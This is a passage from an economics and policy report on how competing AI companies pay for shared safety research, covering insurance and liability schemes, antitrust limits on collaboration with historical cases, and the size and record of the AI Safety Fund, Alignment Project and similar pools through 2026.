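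Insurers do not always use their position this way. Trout reports that critics have found insurers underpricing risks to win customers and encouraging policyholders to comply superficially or hide information. A single mutual would not have to compete for customers, but its owners would be the companies it is meant to discipline, and they might prefer low premiums to expensive research. It would also have to price accidents that have never happened. And because insurers do not account for losses above their policy limits, the mutual would have little reason to fund research on the worst cases.

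### Topping up what companies give

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, suggests that the government insure catastrophes too large for any private insurer. Developers would pay it a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power used and on risk estimates from a regular survey of experts. The American government charged nuclear operators for a similar guarantee, but it based the fee on a plant's maximum power, so an operator could not lower it by being more careful. Under Trout's plan, fees would fall if experts believed that research had reduced the risk.

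The government would return some of this money as top-ups to safety projects that developers chose to support. The amount would follow quadratic funding, a formula that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl published in 2019. If four companies give *c*₁ to *c*₄, the project receives

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + √*c*₃ + √*c*₄)²,

and the government pays the difference between this and the companies' own gifts. Many contributors attract a much larger top-up than one contributor who gives the same amount:

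| Gifts | Companies pay | Government adds | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies give $2.5m each | $10m | $30m | $40m |
| Three give $2.5m each, one gives nothing | $7.5m | $15m | $22.5m |
| One gives $10m, three give nothing | $10m | $0 | $10m |

If the fourth company withdraws its $2.5 million, the project loses $17.5 million. Assuming the company gets $0.40 of benefit per dollar of project funding and loses none of that benefit to competition, it would give up $7 million to save $2.5 million, so it no longer gains by holding back.

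The formula also produces the total funding that is best for the group. When all four companies give equally, one more dollar from any of them adds about $4 to the project. Each therefore keeps giving until another dollar of research is worth only 25 cents to it, and so a dollar to the four together. This meets the Samuelson condition, and no one has to ask the companies how much they value the research.

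But the top-up reflects only what contributors want. If *r* is above the break-even level of 0.375, the companies' gifts shrink to zero even though the public would gain from them. Trout's fees are meant to correct this by charging developers for the danger they create, which gives them a reason to reduce it. Because the fees depend on experts' estimates of risk, the top-ups can be no better than those estimates. Developers would take part in the survey of experts, and they have a reason to understate the danger. Trout would reward answers that turn out to be more common than the other experts predicted, which makes honesty the best strategy for each expert if most of the others are honest. Trout would also either exclude a developer's own answers when calculating its fee or ensure that independent experts greatly outnumbered developers.

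The formula is also easy to cheat. A company that gave $10 million in its own name would get no top-up, but if it gave $2.5 million through each of four subsidiaries, the government would add $30 million. The rules would soon have to settle whether sister companies such as Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs count as one contributor or two when they support the same project. Companies could also agree to support each other's favourite projects. Trout acknowledges both problems, proposes safeguards against them, and says the method needs more testing.

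### Making companies pay for one another's disasters

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one company's system caused more damage than the company could pay for, the other leading AI companies would have to cover the rest. Each company's share would depend on the risk it posed, judged by figures such as computing power and revenue from AI. American states already do something similar when an insurer fails, by charging the surviving insurers to pay its customers' claims.

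Suppose a company causes $100 billion of damage and can pay only $30 billion. Under shared liability, three other companies owe the remaining $70 billion, in shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the chance of such an accident is 1% a year, this liability costs the three an expected $700 million a year. A $40 million research project that cut the chance by a fifth would save them $140 million a year, including $70 million for the company with the largest share and $42 million for the next. Each would also want the company most likely to cause the accident to have the results, whether or not it had paid for the research. Shared liability thus weakens the motive to keep safety methods from rivals, a motive that exclusive access strengthens.

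It does not determine who pays for the research. In this example, two companies would each gain by funding the whole project in its first year, so each might wait for the other to do it. Friedman expects companies to respond with agreements to develop and share safety tools, outside audits, and mutual insurance with lower premiums for safer members. Nuclear operators have lived under a similar rule since 1975. If the cost of an accident exceeds the responsible plant's insurance, every operator in the country owes up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Operators were already liable for one another's accidents, but they founded INPO only after Three Mile Island showed them what an accident could do.

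A company that expects others to pay for its disasters may take more risks. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the responsible company exhaust its own resources before the others contribute. It would then face the same losses as under present law, where the victims bear whatever it cannot pay. But Friedman notes that bankruptcy might break up a company that was close to an important safety advance, or hand its technology to someone less careful. So he also considers having the others contribute sooner, with the responsible company repaying them over time.

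The rule would have little effect if courts rarely held AI companies liable. It also cannot raise money the industry does not have. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and an AI disaster on that scale would probably cause the shares of every AI company to collapse. Careful companies would object to paying for a reckless competitor, and some might try to drive it out of business instead of helping it become safer. Friedman expects courts to uphold genuine safety agreements between competitors, but he suggests writing an antitrust exemption into the law to remove any doubt.

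## Antitrust law and the risk of collusion

Antitrust law treats cooperation between competitors with suspicion, even when its purpose is safety. When AI companies meet to discuss shared research, they have a chance to agree on other things, such as what to charge or when to release their next models, and such an agreement could benefit all of them at their customers' expense. Antitrust law rarely matters when two foundations split the cost of a research project, because they don't compete to sell anything.

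### What the companies agree to do

Jointly funding research carries the least legal risk. If four companies each give $10 million to a fund that develops tests for dangerous capabilities, each can still price and release its products as it likes.

Agreeing on what to research is riskier, because companies also compete by trying different ideas. A list of topics for the fund does little harm if each company can still study anything else with its own money. The problem arises if they also agree not to study a topic, for instance because a discovery would force them all to make expensive changes.

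Companies can also learn sensitive information about each other through a fund. A company that learns that its rival won't release a new model before autumn has less reason to hurry or to cut its prices. A warning about a new kind of cyberattack reveals much less. *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a law-firm article published by Mondaq, similarly treats information about vulnerabilities, incidents and defensive techniques as safer to share than information about release timing, training investment and model capabilities.

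Agreeing to slow products down carries the most legal risk. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) considers a scheme in which companies tell one another when a model fails a safety test, and all stop developing models of that kind until they have fixed the problem. This might be very useful, but a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output, which is one of the main things antitrust law forbids. A company that decides on its own to delay a model doesn't face this risk.

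### How American law judges joint research

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A court first asks whether the companies made an agreement, then whether it is of a kind, such as price fixing or dividing up customers, that is illegal *per se*. Companies cannot defend a *per se* illegal agreement by pointing to its benefits.

Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can respond that it also has competitive benefits, such as research that none of them would have done alone. If they show this, the plaintiff can still win by proving that the companies could have achieved the same benefits with fewer restrictions on competition.

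Safety is not a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. AI companies could therefore defend a research fund as a source of better tests, but would struggle to defend a joint delay by arguing that competition makes AI unsafe.

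The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. Courts must judge such research under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages for the notified conduct, plus interest and costs, instead of the usual triple damages. A plaintiff who brings a frivolous case may also have to pay the members' legal fees.

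Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993, and in 2004 to organisations that develop technical standards. The 2004 amendment protects these organisations but not the companies that take part in them.

The Act does not cover exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales that the research doesn't reasonably require, or, as Felstead points out, agreements that restrict output. It also generally excludes agreements that restrict or require members' other research, so it might not protect the clause suggested earlier, which forbids companies from cutting their other safety grants when they join a pool. A fund could instead ask each company to publish its safety spending.

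### The European exemption and the gap in American guidance

The European Union exempts some research agreements from antitrust law in advance. Its current regulation took effect in July 2023 and covers joint research and research that one party pays another to do. According to the regulation's preamble, such cooperation is most likely to bring progress when the parties contribute complementary skills or assets (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

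Competitors qualify for the automatic exemption only if their combined market share is no more than 25%. All parties must have full access to the final results, and they may not use the agreement to limit output, fix prices or block one another's unrelated research. A fund that publishes everything easily meets the access rule, but the leading AI companies together probably exceed 25% of any market for advanced models. Exceeding the limit would not make their fund illegal, but without the certainty of an exemption, they would have to assess for themselves whether its benefits outweighed any harm to competition.

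The United States once had similar thresholds. Under guidelines from 2000, the two antitrust agencies normally did not challenge a collaboration if its members had no more than 20% of the market, or, for research, if at least three other independent efforts could compete with it. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They opened a joint inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still under way, and the agencies do not appear to have issued a replacement by early December.

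Companies can still ask the Justice Department for a "business review", in which it says whether it would challenge a specific plan. A favourable answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs, though courts may give it some weight.

### The car makers who shared their patents

In 1953 the American car makers began working together to reduce pollution from their vehicles, and in 1955 they agreed to share patents on pollution controls without royalties. Los Angeles had severe smog at the time, and the arrangement looked like a public service.

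In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The department alleged that the companies had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls, and had agreed that none of them would fit a new device before the others.

One of the devices was a valve that sent polluting gases from the crankcase back into the engine to burn. According to the government, the companies could have fitted it nationwide on their 1962 models, and some were willing to, but they agreed to wait until the 1963 models. The government said they later delayed an improvement to the valve. It also alleged that in 1964 they agreed to tell California officials that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. California then approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which made controls compulsory on the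 1966 models, and the car makers managed to fit their own to those models.

The companies settled in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. They accepted a ban on agreeing to delay pollution controls and on exchanging confidential information about them, and they had to license the shared patents for free to anyone who asked. Since there was no trial, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

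Even without a secret agreement, the patent arrangement gave each company little reason to invest, as in the earlier models of firms that share results but not research budgets. A car maker that paid for a better device would also have shown regulators that every company could afford to do more. The independent manufacturers had the opposite incentive, because they had to prove their devices worked in order to sell them. An AI safety fund therefore has a good reason to support outside researchers who gain by showing that a safety measure is possible.

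A later European case shows how legitimate technical cooperation can turn into collusion. Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler met to discuss technology for cleaning diesel exhaust, and agreed not to compete on cleaning it beyond what the law required. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million, while Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the arrangement. The Commission did not object to some of the companies' joint work, such as their efforts to standardise the opening for refilling the cleaning fluid.

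### The tobacco companies' research council

In December 1953, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of leading American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. The following month they published an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to fund research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". They created an organisation that later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

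On paper, the council had several features of a well-designed pool. Companies paid in proportion to their sales, a board of outside scientists reviewed grant applications, and researchers could publish their results. The scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, had earlier led the organisation that became the American Cancer Society. The council gave out close to $300 million over about four decades.

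Much of the money paid for respectable basic research on how cancer and other diseases develop, but little went to finding out whether cigarettes caused them. The companies could cite their spending as a sign of good faith and the continuing research as a sign that the question was still open. Industry lawyers also selected "special projects" without the scientific board's approval, partly to produce evidence and witnesses for lawsuits.

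In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major cigarette companies had deceived the public for decades and that the council had been part of the scheme. She also found that the companies had an understanding not to do certain research on smoking and health in their own laboratories. The council had already closed by then, under legal settlements that the companies reached in 1998.

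The council could mislead the public without anyone falsifying an experiment, mainly through its choice of research questions. An AI fund could go wrong in a similar way by paying for excellent studies of systems that do not exist yet while rejecting any project that measured the harm done by a chatbot already on sale. Even if every published paper were sound, the companies could still cite the fund as evidence that they were dealing with the problem.

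The analogy is limited because cigarette companies knew that an honest answer would threaten their main product, whereas AI companies often benefit from learning how their models fail. Some AI companies also publish alarming findings about their own systems. But the temptation exists wherever a clear result would invite regulation or lawsuits, and Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect such topics even in their own laboratories.

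### Does joint research lead to higher prices?

These two cases became famous because something had apparently gone wrong, so they don't show how often joint research leads to collusion. Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts tried to find out in *Collusion Through Joint R&D* (2014) by studying American research joint ventures registered under the 1984 law.

Investigators rarely see a secret agreement, so the economists looked for its effect on market share. If a venture only lowers its members' costs, they can sell more and their share rises. If members use the venture to restrict output and raise prices, some customers switch to other firms and the members' share falls.

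A simple example shows why this works. Suppose three identical companies sell the same product, the price is $200 minus total output, and each unit costs $100 to make. Two of them form a joint venture:

| What the venture does | Members' share of sales | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | $125 |
| Cuts members' costs to $90 | 75% | $120 |
| Leads members to set output together | 50% | $133 |
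| Does both | 57% | $130 |

In the last row, the members have lower costs but customers still pay more, and the fall in the members' market share reveals the collusion. If the venture cut costs to $75, the price would return to $125 and the members' share to 67%. The collusion would then go undetected, but customers would be no worse off than before the venture.

Companies do not join ventures at random, and a company that is already losing customers may be keener to join. The economists adjusted for this and for differences in research spending. They found that ventures between companies that did not compete made their members more efficient. But where direct competitors were linked through several ventures at once, the results pointed to collusion that harmed customers.

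The leading AI companies compete directly and already meet through the Frontier Model Forum and its information-sharing agreement, so this evidence raises more concern about adding more joint bodies than about one small fund. However, the evidence comes from ordinary commercial research, and members of a fund that only sends money to an outside administrator would have fewer occasions to meet than companies that run a laboratory together.

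### The dispute over a waiver in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of the most powerful AI models. He wrote that the American government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as reported in a Reuters story in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

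OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, by contrast, said two days later that the company would not wait for an exemption, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and that these talks did not require a waiver. Business Today reported that the companies were also planning an industry standards body.

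The two companies may have disagreed less than it seemed. Citing Bloomberg, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* describes the talks as cooperation on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow development. Lehane could be right that companies may discuss safety without a waiver, and Amodei could still be right that agreeing on pace without one would be legally dangerous.

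American officials were mostly unsympathetic to a special exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought the combination would protect established companies from challengers, though he said he was giving his personal opinion. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint.

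Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, said on 17 September that any leading AI company with a concern could have a meeting, but that none had asked for one, according to a Bloomberg report that Perfil published as *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He also said the government was considering whether to update its guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks to cover AI. The agencies said in that guidance, from 2014, that properly designed exchanges of technical threat data were unlikely to break the law. Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement under President Biden, said that genuine safety cooperation needed no exemption because the law did not prohibit it.

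Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan reports that the plaintiffs relied almost entirely on public statements and did not claim that the companies' safety concerns were fake. They cited the discussion of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky. These are only allegations, but they may make executives more reluctant to ask for legal guidance in public.

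Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had proposed a much narrower exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Bloomberg reported that lawmakers had added the senators' proposal to the annual defence bill. It would help companies exchange warnings but do little for a fund that collects money and publishes its results.

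In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted the agencies to issue guidance or respond quickly to business review requests. One warned that industries had long adopted anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The panel's low support for an exemption is notable because the Chamber is a business lobby.

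On 3 December the Justice Department issued guidance on corporate use of AI. It covers companies' internal controls and how prosecutors will judge them (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). It does not settle what competitors may do together.

### A real fear or a convenient excuse?

Felstead argues that legal uncertainty deters useful cooperation even when the companies would probably win in court. Anthropic asked for guidance on safety coordination in a 2024 submission to the US government, well before the dispute over pacing. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems but used only models that were already public. Felstead suggests that they may have feared that sharing unreleased ones would draw scrutiny. They may also simply have wanted to protect trade secrets.

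However, the AI Safety Fund went ahead in 2023 without an exemption, as did the Forum's information-sharing agreement in 2025. Companies in other industries have registered many joint ventures under the 1984 law. Filing a notification costs little, and a company that badly wanted to cooperate could at least have asked for a meeting before September 2026.

Suppose joining a research fund brings a 2% chance of a lawsuit that would cost a company $20 million, for an expected cost of $0.4 million. In the four-company example with no competed-away share, a company is $6 million better off if it holds back, so the temptation to free-ride is a much stronger reason not to pay. The lawsuit figures are invented, but if a lawsuit cost $20 million, its chance would have to reach 30% before the legal risk mattered as much as free-riding.

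An agreement to delay new models carries more antitrust risk than a shared research fund. It could affect billions of dollars in sales, the 1984 law does not protect it, and consumers have already sued over an alleged agreement of this kind. Fear of antitrust law is therefore a believable reason to avoid a joint slowdown, and perhaps to keep unreleased models away from rivals, but a weak reason for not contributing to a fund.

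### How to design the fund

An independent administrator can keep competitors from dealing with one another directly. Each company would send its money, and any sensitive information that a project needs, to the administrator, who would not share the information with the other contributors. If contributions depend on revenue, the companies can report their figures confidentially to an auditor. They should not privately agree to finance the fund by adding the same charge to every answer they sell, because that would look like price fixing. Such a levy is much safer if a government imposes it.

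Publishing results openly makes the fund less likely to shut out smaller companies. Reserving results for contributors would give excluded rivals a reason to sue. If a finding is too dangerous to publish at once, the administrator can decide how long to withhold it and whom to warn.

Contributors should also have no veto over grants. Suppose each of four companies would block one proposal in ten because the results might embarrass it, and their objections are independent. Together they would block about 34% of proposals, including many that the public most needs. Companies can still suggest topics and point out technical mistakes, preferably in writing that the fund publishes, but people with no financial ties to them should choose the projects.

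Contributors can get around such a rule. The tobacco council's lawyers, for example, financed projects outside the scientific board's review. An AI fund should therefore send every grant through the same committee and refuse money earmarked for a particular researcher. Contributors can also punish an unwelcome study by declining to renew their support. Non-refundable payments over several years would weaken that threat, and a substantial share of public or philanthropic money would help the fund survive if a company stopped contributing.

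## What AI companies have paid into shared funds since 2023

Theory gives several reasons to expect that competing AI companies will put little into a common fund. Since 2023 they have contributed to at least two pools for AI safety research. The table compares these with a fund for mathematics that Anthropic and OpenAI joined on the same day:

| Fund | Date | Announced total | AI companies | Other contributors | Administrator | Are individual shares public? |
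|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | Over $10m, later put at $12m | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Three philanthropic organisations and the investor Jaan Tallinn | Meridian Institute, then the Frontier Model Forum | No |
| Alignment Project | July 2025, enlarged February 2026 | Over £15m, then £27m | Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, later OpenAI and Microsoft | Public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropies, investors | UK AI Security Institute | Only OpenAI's £5.6m in the 2026 announcements |
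| Simons Foundation mathematics initiative | October 2026 | $15m | Anthropic, OpenAI | Simons Foundation | Simons Foundation | Yes, $5m from each company |

Technology companies also share the cost of some child-safety software. Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox were among the first backers of ROOST, a non-profit launched in February 2025 that builds free tools for detecting child abuse material and other harmful content. At launch, it had raised more than $27 million from companies and philanthropies for its first four years.

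### Two years to give out $9 million

When the AI Safety Fund began, the Frontier Model Forum called the $10 million "initial funding". The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts the total at $12 million but doesn't explain the increase. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second.

One grant paid the non-profit SecureBio to develop a test of whether an AI model can help solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. The test has 322 questions, many with original photographs and microscope images, and companies, regulators and academics can use it. Another grant paid Nemesys Insights to write roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. At the end of 2025, the company had not released them because reviewers were still considering whether the prompts would help an attacker.

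The fund may also have paid for work that companies neglect. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on the safety of interactions among many AI systems. Two of the 11 second-round projects listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* study this, one at the University of Toronto and one at the Institute for Decentralized AI. But at least six of the others develop tests for biological, cyber or similar dangers, which companies already had some reason to fund. Judging by topic alone, most of the second round could have replaced company spending.

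The money went out slowly. According to an earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the last call for proposals closed in January 2025. The Meridian Institute then announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The Forum made the awards in November 2025 and announced them in December. The change probably delayed the awards by some months, though the Forum has not given a reason for the delay.

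The fund is also less independent now that the Frontier Model Forum manages its grants. The Forum is a trade association whose board consists of representatives of its member companies, so the contributors oversee the organisation that distributes their money. It is unclear whether they also choose the projects, because the Forum describes a "rigorous review process" but doesn't say who has the final word. The second round did include a grant that could produce unflattering results for the companies, to Apollo Research for work on detecting AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals.

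There is no sign that anyone has replenished the fund. In August 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page listed the original contributors and said that the "remaining funds" would go to narrow, urgent projects. As of that September, the news list in the Forum's *Publications* didn't mention a new contribution either. The two rounds leave at most $2.8 million of the $12 million, before administrative costs. In the annual report, the Forum's director puts the amount allocated at more than $10 million, which would leave less than $2 million.

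A pool that takes two years to give out $9 million does not urgently need more money. A contributor could reasonably have waited for the first grants to produce results, or for the fund to settle under its new administrator. Free-riding, with each company waiting for another to top up the fund, would be a more convincing explanation if the fund had run out, asked for more and received nothing.

### Did later contributors add money or replace it?

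The Alignment Project pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It started with more than £15 million. In February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and four other partners joined, and the total rose by £12 million to £27 million (about $36 million), according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI's £5.6 million made up nearly half of the increase and about a fifth of the total.

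Going by the totals, the new money did not replace any of the old. If the early partners had cut their gifts, as the basic theory of crowding out predicts, the total would have risen by less than the newcomers contributed. The 60 grants averaged £450,000. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects and the extra £12 million for about 27 more.

However, the early partners had already announced their support, and withdrawing would have been embarrassing. Crowding out was more likely in the next round. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round in summer 2026. By August, applications were closed, and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute still expected to run other academic grants.

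The institute didn't say why it changed its plans. It may have spent all the money, since it describes the whole £27 million as awarded in the first round. In that case, the newcomers may have paid for a larger first round instead of a second one. If the early partners would otherwise have found £12 million for a second round, the newcomers sped up the research but did not add to it, whereas they added the full £12 million if there would never have been a second round.

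OpenAI's £5.6 million gift could also have crowded out money it would have given directly to outside alignment researchers. If it would otherwise have given them £3 million, for example, the gift added only £2.6 million to the field. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said that the gift "complements our internal alignment work", but no announcement says what OpenAI would have done without the pool.

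### Who joined late and who stayed out

Six companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2025, and none of the shared arrangements for safety research lists all six as funders:

| Company | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project | Member of the Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | From July 2025 | Founder |
| Google | Yes | Not listed | Founder |
| Microsoft | Yes | From February 2026 | Founder |
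| OpenAI | Yes | From February 2026 | Founder |
| Amazon | Not listed | From July 2025 | From May 2024 |
| Meta | Not listed | Not listed | From May 2024 |

Free-riding could explain the gaps, since Amazon and Meta can use everything the AI Safety Fund publishes and Google can use the Alignment Project's results. But the fund had already collected its money and started its first round when Amazon and Meta joined the Forum, so perhaps nobody asked them to pay. Amazon later supported the Alignment Project, so it probably doesn't refuse on principle to pay for open research. Sydney Levine, a Google DeepMind scientist, sits on the project's advisory board, so Google contributes some expertise even though it isn't listed as a funder.

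Of the six, Meta has the record most like a free-rider's. But it may pay for open safety research in other ways, and its absence from two donor lists is weak evidence about its total contribution.

OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project seven months after it began. The waiting game described earlier is a poor fit for their late payments, because in it nobody pays once someone else has. That model suits a single job that one payer can complete, but more money let the Alignment Project fund more research projects, so latecomers still had something to gain.

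Their decision looks more like the response to seed money in the fundraising experiment at the University of Central Florida. By February 2026, the project had government backing, an expert board and more than 800 applications, which may have persuaded the two companies that it was worth supporting. Alternatively, the companies may have decided to join in July 2025 and taken seven months to agree on terms. The announcements don't give the date of the decision, so either explanation is possible.

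### Equal sums on the same day

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced $5 million for the Simons Foundation's initiative to help mathematicians deal with rapid advances in AI. The money will pay for workshops, conferences and other programmes where mathematicians can check results produced with AI and develop shared standards. The foundation will manage the awards.

The announcement doesn't show why the two companies, which compete for the same customers, paid equal amounts. They may have agreed in private that each would pay if the other did. The foundation could equally have asked both for the same amount, or one company could have heard what its rival was planning and matched it to avoid looking stingy. The equal payments don't establish the conditional cooperation that Fischbacher and colleagues observed in students, because a conditional cooperator gives more after learning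 what others gave, and neither company was publicly responding to the other.

The sums may also be less equal than they look. In statements quoted by NDTV, Anthropic said its $5 million consists of "funding, compute, and Claude access", while OpenAI described $5 million in funding and promised access to its models and computing as well. If half of Anthropic's contribution were computing and model access, and these cost the company 40% of their selling price, its $5 million contribution would cost it $3.5 million, while OpenAI would pay $5 million in cash plus the cost of the access. Anthropic has not published the actual split.

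Both companies also had commercial reasons to pay. OpenAI said the programme would help mathematicians understand and build on its recently published results, which would make those results more useful and credible. Mathematicians who learn to use the companies' models may keep using them. The initiative shows that the two rivals can support the same fund, but it is weak evidence that they would do so for research with less commercial value.

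### What the Forum charges its members

The Frontier Model Forum depends on fees from its members. Its tax return for its first year, July 2023 to June 2024, lists $2 million in membership dues, $1.03 million in spending and no grants, according to Siviq, a website that republishes American non-profits' tax filings. The Meridian Institute held the AI Safety Fund's money at the time, so that money was separate from these dues.

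Neither the return nor the Forum's website gives the fee per member. Four equal fees would come to $500,000 each, and the Forum was still owed exactly $500,000 at the end of the year. Its annual report gives revenue of $2 million for fiscal 2024 and $3 million for fiscal 2025. With six members, $3 million also comes to $500,000 each. A flat fee of $500,000 seems likely, though unequal fees could produce the same totals.

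A flat fee falls most heavily on the smallest member. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $100 million at the end of 2023, so $500,000 would have been around 0.5% of it. For Alphabet, Google's parent, it would have been less than 0.0002%. SEMATECH avoided most of this difference by charging percentage-based dues. Olson would have expected the largest member to bear the extra burden.

The Frontier Model Forum's dues are more reliable than gifts to the AI Safety Fund. According to the Forum's *Membership* page in September 2024, new members had to support the organisation financially for at least three years. Members get a seat on the board, take part in working groups and exchange warnings that outsiders don't see, so a company that stops paying can lose these benefits. No contributor to the AI Safety Fund has publicly made a similar commitment, and a company that doesn't pay can still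 use the published results.

This fits the theory that companies pay more readily for a club good than for a public good, but the amounts are small in both cases. Three years of dues at $500,000 a year come to $1.5 million. If four companies had split the AI Safety Fund equally, each would have paid at most $3 million, and less after subtracting the philanthropists' share.

### How small the pools are

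Alphabet had revenue of $307 billion in 2023, and Microsoft had $212 billion in the year to June 2023. The whole AI Safety Fund, including the philanthropists' money, equaled about 20 minutes of Alphabet's revenue, or $23 for every $1 million of the two companies' combined revenue.

A $3 million contribution would have been about 3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2023, a serious expense for a young company that was losing money. The pool may have been small partly because the companies wanted to pay similar amounts and the smallest could not afford much. Anthropic has since grown enough that this would no longer explain a small pool.

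OpenAI's £5.6 million gift to the Alignment Project was worth about $7.5 million. The company's 2025 revenue was about $13 billion, according to press reports, so the gift equaled roughly five hours of revenue. Even if Alphabet had paid for the entire AI Safety Fund, it would have given a smaller share of its revenue than OpenAI did.

A company's contributions are better compared with its own spending on safety research than with its revenue, which shows only what it could pay. The announcements of these funds don't give safety budgets, so it is impossible to tell whether companies put 1% or 20% of their safety spending into pools. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power for safety research in 2023 but didn't disclose the total.

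The companies have committed much larger sums to causes they control. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying the economic effects of AI. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *300 مليار دولار.. لماذا يتجه عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى الأعمال الخيرية؟* reports that in May OpenAI set aside $250 million for similar work. It also reports that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of the company, says it has paid out $855 million since March 2026. Perhaps little of this money is for safety research.

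### Why the pools have stayed small

Free-riding is the obvious explanation for the modest sums and for the companies missing from each list, but it doesn't easily explain why anyone paid at all. The contributors must have expected some private benefit or cared about the result for its own sake.

The best evidence for free-riding comes from outside AI safety. Meta and two Alphabet companies agreed to put $300 million into Biohub's cell data in return for a year's head start on the results. That is 25 times the size of the AI Safety Fund. But the data may also help the companies build profitable products, so it is unclear how much of the difference in funding is due to the head start.

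Pools may also be small because companies prefer work they control and do it themselves. The public may lose little from this if in-house safety budgets are large and cover neglected topics. Those budgets are not public, but the papers that Delaney and colleagues counted suggest that some topics received very little attention, at least until mid-2024.

Another possibility is that there are too few good projects. The numbers of applicants count against this:

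| Round | Proposals | Funded | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, second round | Over 100 | 11 | About $470,000 |
| Alignment Project, first round | Over 800 | 60 | £450,000 |

Both funds turned away around nine in ten applicants. Many of the rejected proposals may have been poor, but the Alignment Project shortlisted 101 and helped applicants improve them. Funding the 41 it then rejected would have cost about £18 million at the average grant. Reviewers may have found serious faults in those too, but a pool could probably have spent somewhat more without running out of competent researchers. The UK AI Security Institute described the response as a reason for optimism about the field.

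A shortage of people to run the grants is more plausible than a shortage of people to receive them. The AI Safety Fund lost its first administrator and took most of a year to choose 11 projects. If a fund can't spend money quickly, donors have less reason to give it more. Hiring more staff might therefore raise more money for research than a better-designed contract would.

Finally, companies may contribute mainly for their reputation. In 2023 the Forum presented the AI Safety Fund as an important part of fulfilling commitments its members had made at the White House. The announcement came a week before Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, and OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project became public as a later summit in India was ending. The summits explain why the companies chose those dates for publicity, but the companies could have had other reasons for paying.

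Reputation would explain both why the pools exist and how large they are. Suppose a company gains $4 million of goodwill from being on a list of contributors, and $1 million is enough to get on the list. It will pay the $1 million but has no reason to pay more, because each further dollar still brings it only 40 cents of research benefit and the list doesn't show how much anyone gave. Publishing the amounts might therefore raise the total, since a company that gave very little would look worse than one that gave a lot.

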